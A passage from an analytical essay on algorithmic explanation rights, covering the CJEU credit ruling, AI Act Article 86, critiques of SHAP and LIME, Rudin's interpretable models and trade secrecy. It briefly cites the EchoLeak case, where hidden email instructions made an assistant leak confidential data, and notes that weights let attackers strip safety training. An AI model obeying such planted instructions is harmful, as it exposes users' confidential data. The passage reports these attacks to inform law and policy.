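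The Vienna court referred the matter to the CJEU, which ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex the system is, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how the company used them.

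The Court also held that a company cannot satisfy this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither is concise and intelligible. The right exists to let people contest decisions, and few people could use an algorithm to do that. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the discrepancy between the favourable result it had sent to CK and the profile that led to her being refused.

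The Court held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a country cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

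The judgment therefore supports only part of the case for keeping algorithms closed. CK is entitled to an explanation rather than a formula, but the company cannot decide alone what stays secret. The contradictory information she received also shows why someone independent may need to inspect the model. An applicant can check an explanation against her own circumstances but not against the model, so she could find a false explanation as convincing as a true one.

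### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a further right to explanation. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. If a deployer uses the output of one of these systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that legislators left this article unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

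Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It probably adds most when a bank employee makes the final decision after looking at the model's score, because the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, but according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), they changed only the dates of obligations they specifically addressed. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), these take effect for Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, and that nobody can yet use the right.

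Some applicants may have to wait longer. Under the transitional rules in Osborne Clarke's text, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new rules take effect. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private bank that keeps its old model might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though its GDPR duties would remain.

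### What legal experts made of real explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether existing explanation methods would meet the GDPR's requirements. They contacted about thirty specialists, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts played a bank's in-house legal consultant. The bank's model, trained on German credit data, was right about 81.5% of the time, and the bank refused anyone whose predicted risk was too high.

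State and colleagues explained the refusals in four ways:

- Global SHAP is a chart of how much each input matters to the model's predictions overall.
- Local SHAP is a chart of how much each input contributed to one customer's result. (SHAP is a form of feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame.)
- DICE is a table of counterfactuals for the customer.
- LORE is a pair of rules, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval.

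Every expert saw global SHAP and two of the other three explanations, first for one refused customer and then for another. The model had correctly judged one customer to be high-risk and had misjudged the other, but the experts' answers differed little between the two.

The experts generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. Global SHAP did worst because it contained nothing about the particular customer. DICE did somewhat better. A small majority of those who saw it thought a customer could use it to contest the decision, but they considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One said it seemed "great to make a customer happy" but would not help her assess the risk of discrimination.

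In the interviews, some experts also asked for a justification, meaning a reason why the bank should be allowed to decide as it did. No counterfactual can provide this. It can show a refused applicant that they would have been accepted without a debt of €10,000, but not why the bank gives that debt as much weight as three years in a job.

Only six people assessed DICE and four assessed LORE, so the comparison between methods is weak evidence. The participants were also lawyers guessing what an average customer would understand. State and colleagues assumed that the bank gave its explanations voluntarily and truthfully, so the experts did not face CK's problem, which makes their doubts about lawfulness more striking.

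### Systemic faults and accidents

Counterfactuals sometimes expose a bad rule. In the earlier example, the bank refused a newcomer because it counted only one of her five years of work. It could truthfully tell her that three years in the job would have been enough. She would object that she has five, and discover that the bank ignores work abroad. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that an income of €50,000 would have been enough, and then she would learn nothing about the rule.

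Even if she discovers the rule, she knows only about her own case, and nobody can see from one file that the bank wrongly refuses newcomers more often than natives. Wachter and colleagues accept this, and expect large-scale statistics to be better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In their experiment with law students, the final counterfactuals for both Black students included a change of race, but those for the three white students did not. A white student who saw only her own counterfactual would have had no sign that the network used race.

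A campaign group could collect explanations from many refused applicants and look for patterns, but its sample would consist of volunteers, and the bank would have selected the answers they received. Publishing error rates, as Cofone and Strandburg propose, would be a more direct way to find the same problem.

Counterfactuals also reveal little about how a fault got into the model. If the bank's formula penalises debt too heavily because a clerk mislabelled some old loans, the applicant can still be told, accurately, that she would have got the loan if she had no debt. That explanation doesn't show her the mistake, which is in training records she hasn't seen.

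The same difficulty arises with accidents. In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft's assistant presumably would not have exposed confidential data if the email had contained no hidden instructions. An investigator already knows that, but she still needs to find out why neither the filter nor the model stopped the attack.

For systems that process images, even finding a sensible counterfactual is hard. The smallest change that alters a model's answer is often a barely visible adjustment to many pixels. Researchers use almost the same calculation to trick image classifiers. If a partly self-driving car fails to slow down for a cyclist, learning that it would have braked if thousands of pixels had been very slightly brighter is little help. Wachter and colleagues thought more research was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about images.

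An injured cyclist may have no right to such an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR was written with decisions such as credit refusals and automated recruitment in mind, and a car's failure to brake is hardly that kind of decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, and the Act deals with AI safety components in cars mainly through separate vehicle legislation.

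## The case against post-hoc explanation and for interpretable models

Feature attribution, the other common kind of post-hoc explanation besides counterfactuals, divides the credit or blame for a decision among the inputs. For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant that her score was 4 points below average, with half the shortfall due to her income and half to her short time in her job. This sounds like a causal explanation, and software can produce these attributions for almost any model.

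Critics argue that these shares depend too much on the choices of whoever calculates them, and sometimes have little to do with the model. For serious decisions, they think the bank should use a model that people can read directly.

### How LIME explains one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates a complicated one around a single case. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, and the network refuses the same applicant. LIME would explain the refusal in five steps:

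1. Make thousands of altered copies of her file, with random changes to income, years in job and debt.
2. Run every copy through the network and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is large if the copy is close to her real file and small if it is not.
4. Fit a simple formula to the scores, so that errors on the close copies count most.
5. Report the multipliers in that formula as the explanation.

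The fourth step looks for the simple model g that minimises

sum over all copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², plus Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the network's score for a copy z, g(z) is the simple model's score for the same copy, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses.

LIME relies on the idea that a short enough piece of a smooth curve looks straight, but somebody has to decide how short the piece should be. If extra income raises the network's score only up to €35,000, a narrow neighbourhood around the applicant's €30,000 will give income a larger multiplier than a wide one will. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may bend so sharply near the case that no simple formula fits it well. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user.

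LIME can be very useful to developers because it can reveal flaws that they would not detect from a model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort forum posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new examples. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

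### How SHAP divides the credit

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies a method from game theory. The economist Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a payment among people who earned it together, when each person's contribution depends on who else takes part. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the people and its score as the payment.

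It starts from a reference, usually the average of some group of people, and replaces the reference values with the applicant's own values one at a time. Each input gets the change in score that follows when its value goes in. Since this change can depend on which values went in earlier, SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of input i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S of the other inputs of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

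- M is the number of inputs, which is 3 for the bank.
- S is a set of inputs that already have the applicant's values, and |S| is how many inputs it contains.
- f(S) is the score the model gives on average when only the inputs in S have her values.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.
- The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

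Suppose the bank adds 2 points for anyone who has both a permanent contract and a guarantor, and the reference applicant has neither. Whichever of these is added second appears to contribute both points. Each is second in half the orders, so each is credited with 1 point.

The bank's original formula has no such combinations, which makes the calculation much easier. As Lundberg and Lee note, when a model is a weighted sum and its inputs are independent, each input's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000, has held a job for 4 years and owes €10,000. This person scores 2 × 4 + 4 − 3 × 1 = 9, and the refused applicant scored 5. SHAP divides the difference of −4 as follows:

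- income: 2 × (3 − 4) = −2
- years in job: 1 × (2 − 4) = −2
- debt: −3 × (1 − 1) = 0

Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley formula gives shares with three sensible properties. The shares add up to the model's output. A missing input gets a share of zero. If developers change a model so that an input contributes more, that input's share does not fall.

This proof makes SHAP seem less arbitrary than LIME, but it doesn't settle which group the bank should use as the reference. If the average is instead €30,000, 2 years and no debt, the explanation changes completely:

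| Reference | Its score | Income | Years in job | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000, 4 years, €10,000 debt | 9 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| €30,000, 2 years, no debt | 8 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The formula, the file and the refusal are the same in both rows, but the refusal is attributed to income and years in job in the first row and to debt in the second. Both references could be reasonable, since the first might be the average of all applicants and the second the average of young borrowers the bank approved.

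As with counterfactuals, the choice could determine whether anyone discovers a mistake. If the debt really belongs to another woman with the same name, only the second explanation would prompt the applicant to object. The first gives debt a share of zero, because owing €10,000 is normal in that group.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) showed the same effect in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, using simulated data with two population groups. They explained one person's result twice, comparing the person first with their own group and then with everybody. Almost all of the credit for the result moved from one input to the other.

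### Testing the explanations

For images, feature attribution usually produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. For some years, researchers judged these maps largely by eye. If a network recognised a bird and the map highlighted the bird, the map seemed right.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of saliency maps that do not rely on how the maps look. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until no trained weights remain. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network to memorise them. That network matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that explains a network should change a great deal in both tests.

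Simple gradient maps, which measure how much a small change in each pixel affects the output, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. The maps from a third group of methods did change numerically, but a viewer could still make out the bird. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a medical scan, where a map cannot be explaining the diagnosis if it stays the same after somebody shuffles all the diagnoses.

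Later researchers adopted these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier built so that its result can be traced to separate patches of the picture. The classifier's maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights. This is good evidence that the maps depend on what the classifier learned, but weaker evidence that they are correct, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent how the network used them.

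Researchers can also test explanations by comparing them with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods, 21 of whom had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards granting it in another.

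Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on four datasets, covering criminal records, loans, news articles and photographs. The amount of disagreement varied a lot:

- On news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time, among the 11 words they ranked highest.
- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.
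- On single pixels, two gradient-based methods had a correlation of 0.001, which is practically no relationship at all.

On the two tabular datasets, the explanation methods tended to disagree at least as much about a neural network as about a simple regression. This is a problem because people need explanations most when the model is complicated.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure somewhat different things, but someone still has to choose one. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen practitioners and researchers and asked how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, they either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

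*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that post-hoc explanation methods agree more. This would spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Such training would also let a company adjust how consistent its explanations look.

### Mathematical limits

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some widely used methods can fail to answer the questions people use them for. For example, an applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering some input would improve her score, or a hospital whether a model that reads X-rays depends on a watermark in the corner.

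The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including the popular methods SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between this case's score and the average score of the reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on that input's effect.

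The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the reference group have values outside the range being asked about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but the bank's original formula is not, because an extra euro of income changes a weighted sum by the same amount everywhere.

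Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any rule for drawing conclusions from the shares satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects a behaviour in models that have it, and specificity is how often it correctly finds nothing in models that don't. Each is taken for the model on which the rule does worst. So if a rule detects the behaviour at least 80% of the time in every model that has it, there are models without the behaviour for which its false alarm rate is at least 80%, or arbitrarily close to 80%. An investigator could do equally well by ignoring the shares and raising the alarm at random in 80% of cases.

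A model with only one input shows why this happens. Suppose a score depends on income alone, and the applicant's score is exactly the average. Because the shares must add up to the difference between her score and the average, income gets a share of zero. Yet if she earned slightly more, her score might rise steeply, fall, or stay the same. The share compares her with other people, so it doesn't tell her how her score would change if her income did.

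The theorem concerns the worst case, and the networks that companies train might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They compared each method's conclusions with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the gradient methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images.

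As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering the question directly by running the model on many altered versions of the input. For a fairly broad class of models, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether ten pixels containing a watermark affect the output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. If each run took half a second, a regulator with access to the model could do this in an afternoon, but an applicant who has only a letter from the bank could not run the test.

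*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) confirms that the difficulty is fundamental by proving that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof is short, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. Suppose that applicants with high incomes nearly always pay high rents. The bank could then train two equally accurate networks, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on rent. A ranking that stays the same when the bank switches between them must be wrong about one of them. The bank can avoid this only by not ranking income against rent, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

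*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) found that a single group of correlated inputs can make attribution fail even for very simple functions. It proposes giving credit to groups of inputs instead. A bank using this method would report one share for income and rent together, which would be more honest but would no longer tell the applicant which of the two mattered.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

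Bordt and colleagues argue that the value of an explanation depends on whether the person giving it and the person receiving it want the same thing. A developer using LIME to find faults in her own classifier has every reason to pick the most revealing method, but a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue has good reason to pick a less revealing one. Under the EU rules on automated decisions, the organisation that made or relied on a decision must normally explain it, so the usual situation in law is like the bank's.

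The bank would not have to lie. It can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and, to some extent, the model itself. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, each of these choices could change the explanation:

- Four methods gave markedly different accounts of the same prediction by the same model.
- On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain them quite differently even for a patient on whom they agreed.
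- On German credit data, each person had more than 100 possible counterfactuals. Fewer than half of those that worked for one type of model also worked for another.

On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP charts for a classifier that was 96% accurate were hard to tell apart from charts for the same classifier trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a court cannot deal with a biased explanation in the usual way, by comparing it with the truth, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. An expert can rule out a method that ignores the model altogether, but has no objective grounds for preferring one of the remaining explanations.

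A dishonest company could go further and deliberately hide a model's bias from explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided only by race or gender, then disguised them by exploiting the artificial cases that both methods use to probe a model. The researchers counted how often a harmless input replaced race or gender at the top of the explanation.

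| Dataset | What decided the outcome | Disguise worked on LIME | Disguise worked on SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The disguise was somewhat less effective against SHAP. When Slack and colleagues split the false credit between two harmless inputs, it worked on 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities. The models disguised against SHAP also kept only 75% to 91% of their original decisions, while those disguised against LIME kept all of them.

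*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such disguises, but the defence protects applicants only if someone independent runs it, and that person needs access to the model. Bordt and colleagues think an examiner with that access no longer needs the explanation. The examiner should test the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing how it treats men and women, and ignore any explanations the company supplies.

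This is a strong argument against relying on a company's explanation as evidence. Explanations can still help applicants, who usually cannot run the model but may spot a wrong fact in their file. Access also has limits. Bordt and colleagues warn that even an examiner with all the code and training data would need a lot of staff and time to check a system that a large team had built.

### Rudin's alternative

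The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, the organisation could use the explanation as its model instead of the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading it cannot tell which. Lundberg and Lee, whose method she criticises, agree about simple models at least: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

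An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly and still misrepresent how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the American tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that the tool depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a formula that uses race can imitate a tool that doesn't. Rudin's objection concerns how COMPAS calculates its scores, not the imbalance in errors that Cofone and Strandburg point out.

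Interpretable models also have practical advantages. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With an interpretable model, they could see what was left out. COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73). A defendant could check the inputs to a three-factor model much more easily.

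Interpretable models also make it easier for developers to find problems in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. Changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came when her team could understand the results, then find and correct errors in the records.

### Many good models

The usual reply is that complicated models are more accurate, so a bank that gives them up will make more mistakes. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as income and debt. Her argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same killing. The set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

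Rashomon set = all models f for which loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε

Here loss measures a model's errors, f* is the best model available and ε is the small amount of extra error that the developers will accept. If the bank's best model is right 87.5% of the time and the bank accepts one percentage point more error, the set contains every model that is right at least 86.5% of the time.

Rudin argues that when the set of models with about the same accuracy is large, it probably contains a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows mathematically that if every complicated model has a simple one close to it, and the good complicated models are numerous and varied, some simple models must be good too. The set is often large when luck affects the outcome. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends partly on later illness or job loss, which can't be predicted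 from the application, so many models end up about equally accurate.

Developers can check this roughly without listing every model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends trying several very different algorithms on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven types of model on loan data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Their accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. The most accurate was an interpretable model that adds up separate risk scores. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and a decision tree with only seven end points reached about 72%. FICO had released the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, and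 the organisers had not expected an interpretable model to do so well.

Credit scorers had noticed this long before. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes an exchange between the statistician Leo Breiman and Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley found that models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well, and that making them more complicated did not help.

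When many models perform well, the reason given for a decision can also depend on which one is used. In the FICO data, scrambling an outside estimate of the borrower's risk increased the errors of one model by 18% and those of the best model by only 1%. Both models were about equally accurate, so a refused applicant might get different reasons depending on which one the lender picked. An interpretable model would accurately show how it reached its result, but not why the lender chose it over another.

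Rudin and colleagues see this freedom as an opportunity. Software can now list all the near-best models of some simple types, and it found 1,365 small decision trees for the COMPAS data. Developers could search such a list for the model that treats groups most equally, and a lawyer in an American discrimination case could search it for a less discriminatory alternative.

### A rule list and COMPAS

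Rudin's best-known example replaces COMPAS with a few rules. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the most accurate short list of if-then rules in data from Broward County, Florida, and produced this:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
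- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares rule lists from CORELS with COMPAS on ten separate portions of the data. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the normal variation between portions. COMPAS's 130 factors therefore added no accuracy. A defendant can work out the rule list's prediction in a few seconds.

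The comparison slightly favours the rule lists. The researchers trained and tested CORELS on cases from the same county, whereas experts had designed COMPAS for general use. COMPAS also gives scores from 1 to 10, but the researchers counted any score of 5 or above as a prediction of arrest. The test therefore leaves out some information that a judge could get from the difference between a 5 and a 10.

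The rule lists were no fairer than COMPAS, since both wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders much more often than white ones. But people can read the rules and challenge them. A defence lawyer could object that arrests partly reflect where police patrol, or that a 20-year-old should not be treated as dangerous just for being male.

COMPAS is also an unusual black box because, as Rudin notes from its documentation, people could probably understand the model if the company published it. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* therefore faced a problem of secrecy more than complexity, and disclosure could have solved it without a new model.

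### What the law could require

Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Since companies earn less from a model that anyone can copy, she suggests paying developers a lump sum for interpretable models and then releasing the models to the public.

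The stricter rule would be hard to enforce. Finding a good simple model can take considerable skill and computing power, so a company's failure to find one proves little, since it may not have tried very hard. The milder rule would at least give a regulator two numbers to compare, and a rival or a university could challenge the company by producing a better simple model.

A regulator would also need to define "interpretable". Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can make sense of a weighted sum with thousands of inputs, even if every weight is visible. People who can read a model may still miss its mistakes. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others which found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting errors.

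Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this. A bank with 1,365 equally accurate models to choose from could still pick the one that suits it best, though it would have to defend a rule that everybody can see.

An interpretable model also leaves some causes hidden. The bank's formula would show the refused applicant how heavily debt counts, but she would still need the training records to trace that weight to mislabelled loans.

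### Images, language and agents

Rudin's evidence for interpretable models is strongest when the data are tables of meaningful facts. A photograph is a grid of pixels, and no short list of rules about single pixels could identify a cyclist. Defenders of black boxes can fairly say that her remedy doesn't exist for many of the systems that cause accidents.

For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images. Such a network might identify a bird by matching its head, throat and feathers to typical examples from a clay-coloured sparrow, then adding up the similarities for each species. The user sees which parts the network matched and how much each match counted. These matches are part of the calculation, unlike a saliency map drawn afterwards. Rudin reports that the networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

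This is an improvement, but it makes only the last stage of the calculation readable. The network still uses many layers of learned weights to measure how similar two patches are. After a crash, an investigator might learn that a car's system had matched a cyclist to a picture of a road sign, but still not know why the network rated the two as similar. Rudin accepts a broad definition of interpretability that varies with the subject. These networks do not meet the stricter definition, which requires that a person can follow the whole calculation.

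Her argument doesn't extend easily to language models. It depends on many models performing about equally well on the same well-defined task, such as predicting who will repay a loan. A seven-branch decision tree can't summarize an email, and a general-purpose assistant has no single outcome to predict and no short list of inputs.

Developers can sometimes use a language model without letting it make the decision. A bank could use one to read payslips and fill in the applicant's income, and let a simple formula decide. The applicant could check the income figure, and the rest would be arithmetic. But this works only if the task includes a separate decision that a formula can make. In the EchoLeak case, the assistant had to work out what to do with whatever text arrived, and no simpler model could have done that.

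## The case for trade secrecy, and its critics

If anyone can read the formula a bank uses to score applicants, so can its competitors. The bank may have needed years of bad loans to learn how heavily debt should count, and another lender could use that knowledge immediately. Trade secret law protects this kind of investment. Companies rely on it when they refuse to show how a model works, sometimes even after the model has harmed someone.

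### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) protects information as a trade secret if it meets three conditions. The information must be secret, meaning that it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And the person who lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

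American law is very similar. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has independent economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. California's statute uses much the same test.

No office registers trade secrets or examines them in advance. A company that marks a document "trade secret" is making a claim, which a court will test only if somebody disputes it. The claim is stronger for some kinds of information an investigator might want than for others.

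| | Is it secret? | Is it valuable because it is secret? | Likely strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source code** | Usually, unless the company has released it | Yes, since a competitor could run or adapt it | Strong |
| **Weights** | Yes, if customers can only use the model through the company's servers | Yes, since a competitor could run the finished model without paying to train it | Strong |
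| **Training-data lists** | The exact list often is, but the general kinds of data rarely are | It depends on how detailed the list is | Mixed |
| **Design thresholds** | Often, though outsiders can sometimes work them out | Usually not very, unless people could exploit them | Often weak |

A list of training data can be a trade secret even if every item on it is public, because selecting the items may have taken a lot of work. But the legal think tank LawAI notes that companies find it easier to claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details, such as a recipe, than for general descriptions, which reveal less.

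The bank's cut-off of 8 is of little use to a lender that doesn't have the formula. Other thresholds could be worth keeping secret. If the bank checks every transfer above a certain amount for fraud, for example, the check becomes much less effective once thieves know the amount.

A company claiming trade secrecy must also have guarded the information. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in a case about training data, lists xAI's precautions. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open datasets only while they need them for a project. The company also uses security alerts and simulates breaches.

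The owner of a valid trade secret can sue only those who obtained, used or disclosed it improperly, not a competitor that discovered the same thing independently. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging new recruits to steal its source code and other confidential information. She held that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft. xAI has appealed.

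The law is less clear when a competitor asks a model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, treats it as an open question whether this is misappropriation if the competitor had agreed to terms forbidding it. In an earlier case, a bot collected more than 43 million quotes from an insurance website in four days. The appeals court held that taking so many could be improper even though each quote was publicly available.

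The EU directive also leaves in place other laws that require companies to disclose information to the public or the authorities in the public interest. So trade secrecy alone does not give a company the right to refuse an investigator's request for information.

### The case for secrecy

Suppose a developer spends €20 million testing 50 mixtures of training text and finds one that makes its assistant much better at answering medical questions. A competitor that learns the winning mixture can skip the tests and charge less for the same quality. Developers who expect this may not run the tests, and patients would then miss out on an improvement without anyone knowing it was possible.

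xAI makes a version of this argument. Many developers train on court websites, it points out, but one that also finds less obvious sources of legal text may build a better legal assistant. It argues that competitors would benefit from learning where its data came from, how much it has and how it cleans them, because they could see what their own training lacks.

Inventors usually protect against copying with patents, which require them to publish an invention but stop others from using it, normally for up to 20 years. Tschider (2021), in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, explains that AI developers often rely on secrecy because other forms of protection are unavailable to them. A trade secret can last forever, but publication destroys it. Judges therefore have good reason to be cautious, since they can't undo a wrongful publication but can later release a document they wrongly kept sealed.

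Companies also fear that disclosure would let people game their systems, which would harm others as well as the company. Cofone and Strandburg, who are generally sceptical of secrecy, accept that gaming wastes applicants' time and effort and makes a score less informative, so the organisation must either do more checks or make worse decisions. For example, if enough applicants hide their debts for a week, a bank may have to demand more paperwork from everybody.

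But secrecy does not always make scores more accurate. Cofone and Strandburg cite two papers on this point. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ganesh Ghalme and others, compares a hidden scoring rule with an open one designed to withstand gaming and finds that the open rule can make fewer errors. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2022), by Qiaochu Wang and others, finds that openness can improve predictions even when gaming takes little effort. Both papers rely largely on mathematical models of how applicants behave, so they show that secrecy can reduce accuracy but not how often it does.

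The security argument is perhaps strongest for language models. If Microsoft published the exact rules of the filter that failed in the EchoLeak case, attackers could write emails that evade them. Someone who has a model's weights can also calculate which inputs will fool it, or retrain it to ignore its safety rules. Security engineers generally prefer systems that stay safe even when attackers know the design, but current language models don't meet that standard.

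Publishing training data could also expose the people in it. The bank's files contain borrowers' incomes and debts, and text from the web contains names and phone numbers. Publishing weights carries some of the same risk. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and others recovered hundreds of passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, some with personal details. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold training metadata, however, because a note that the bank's files date from 2015 to 2019 reveals nothing about any borrower.

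### Publication and confidential disclosure

Most of these harms depend on who receives the information. Giving records to an investigator who works for a court or regulator and has promised to keep them confidential does not disclose them to competitors or loan applicants.

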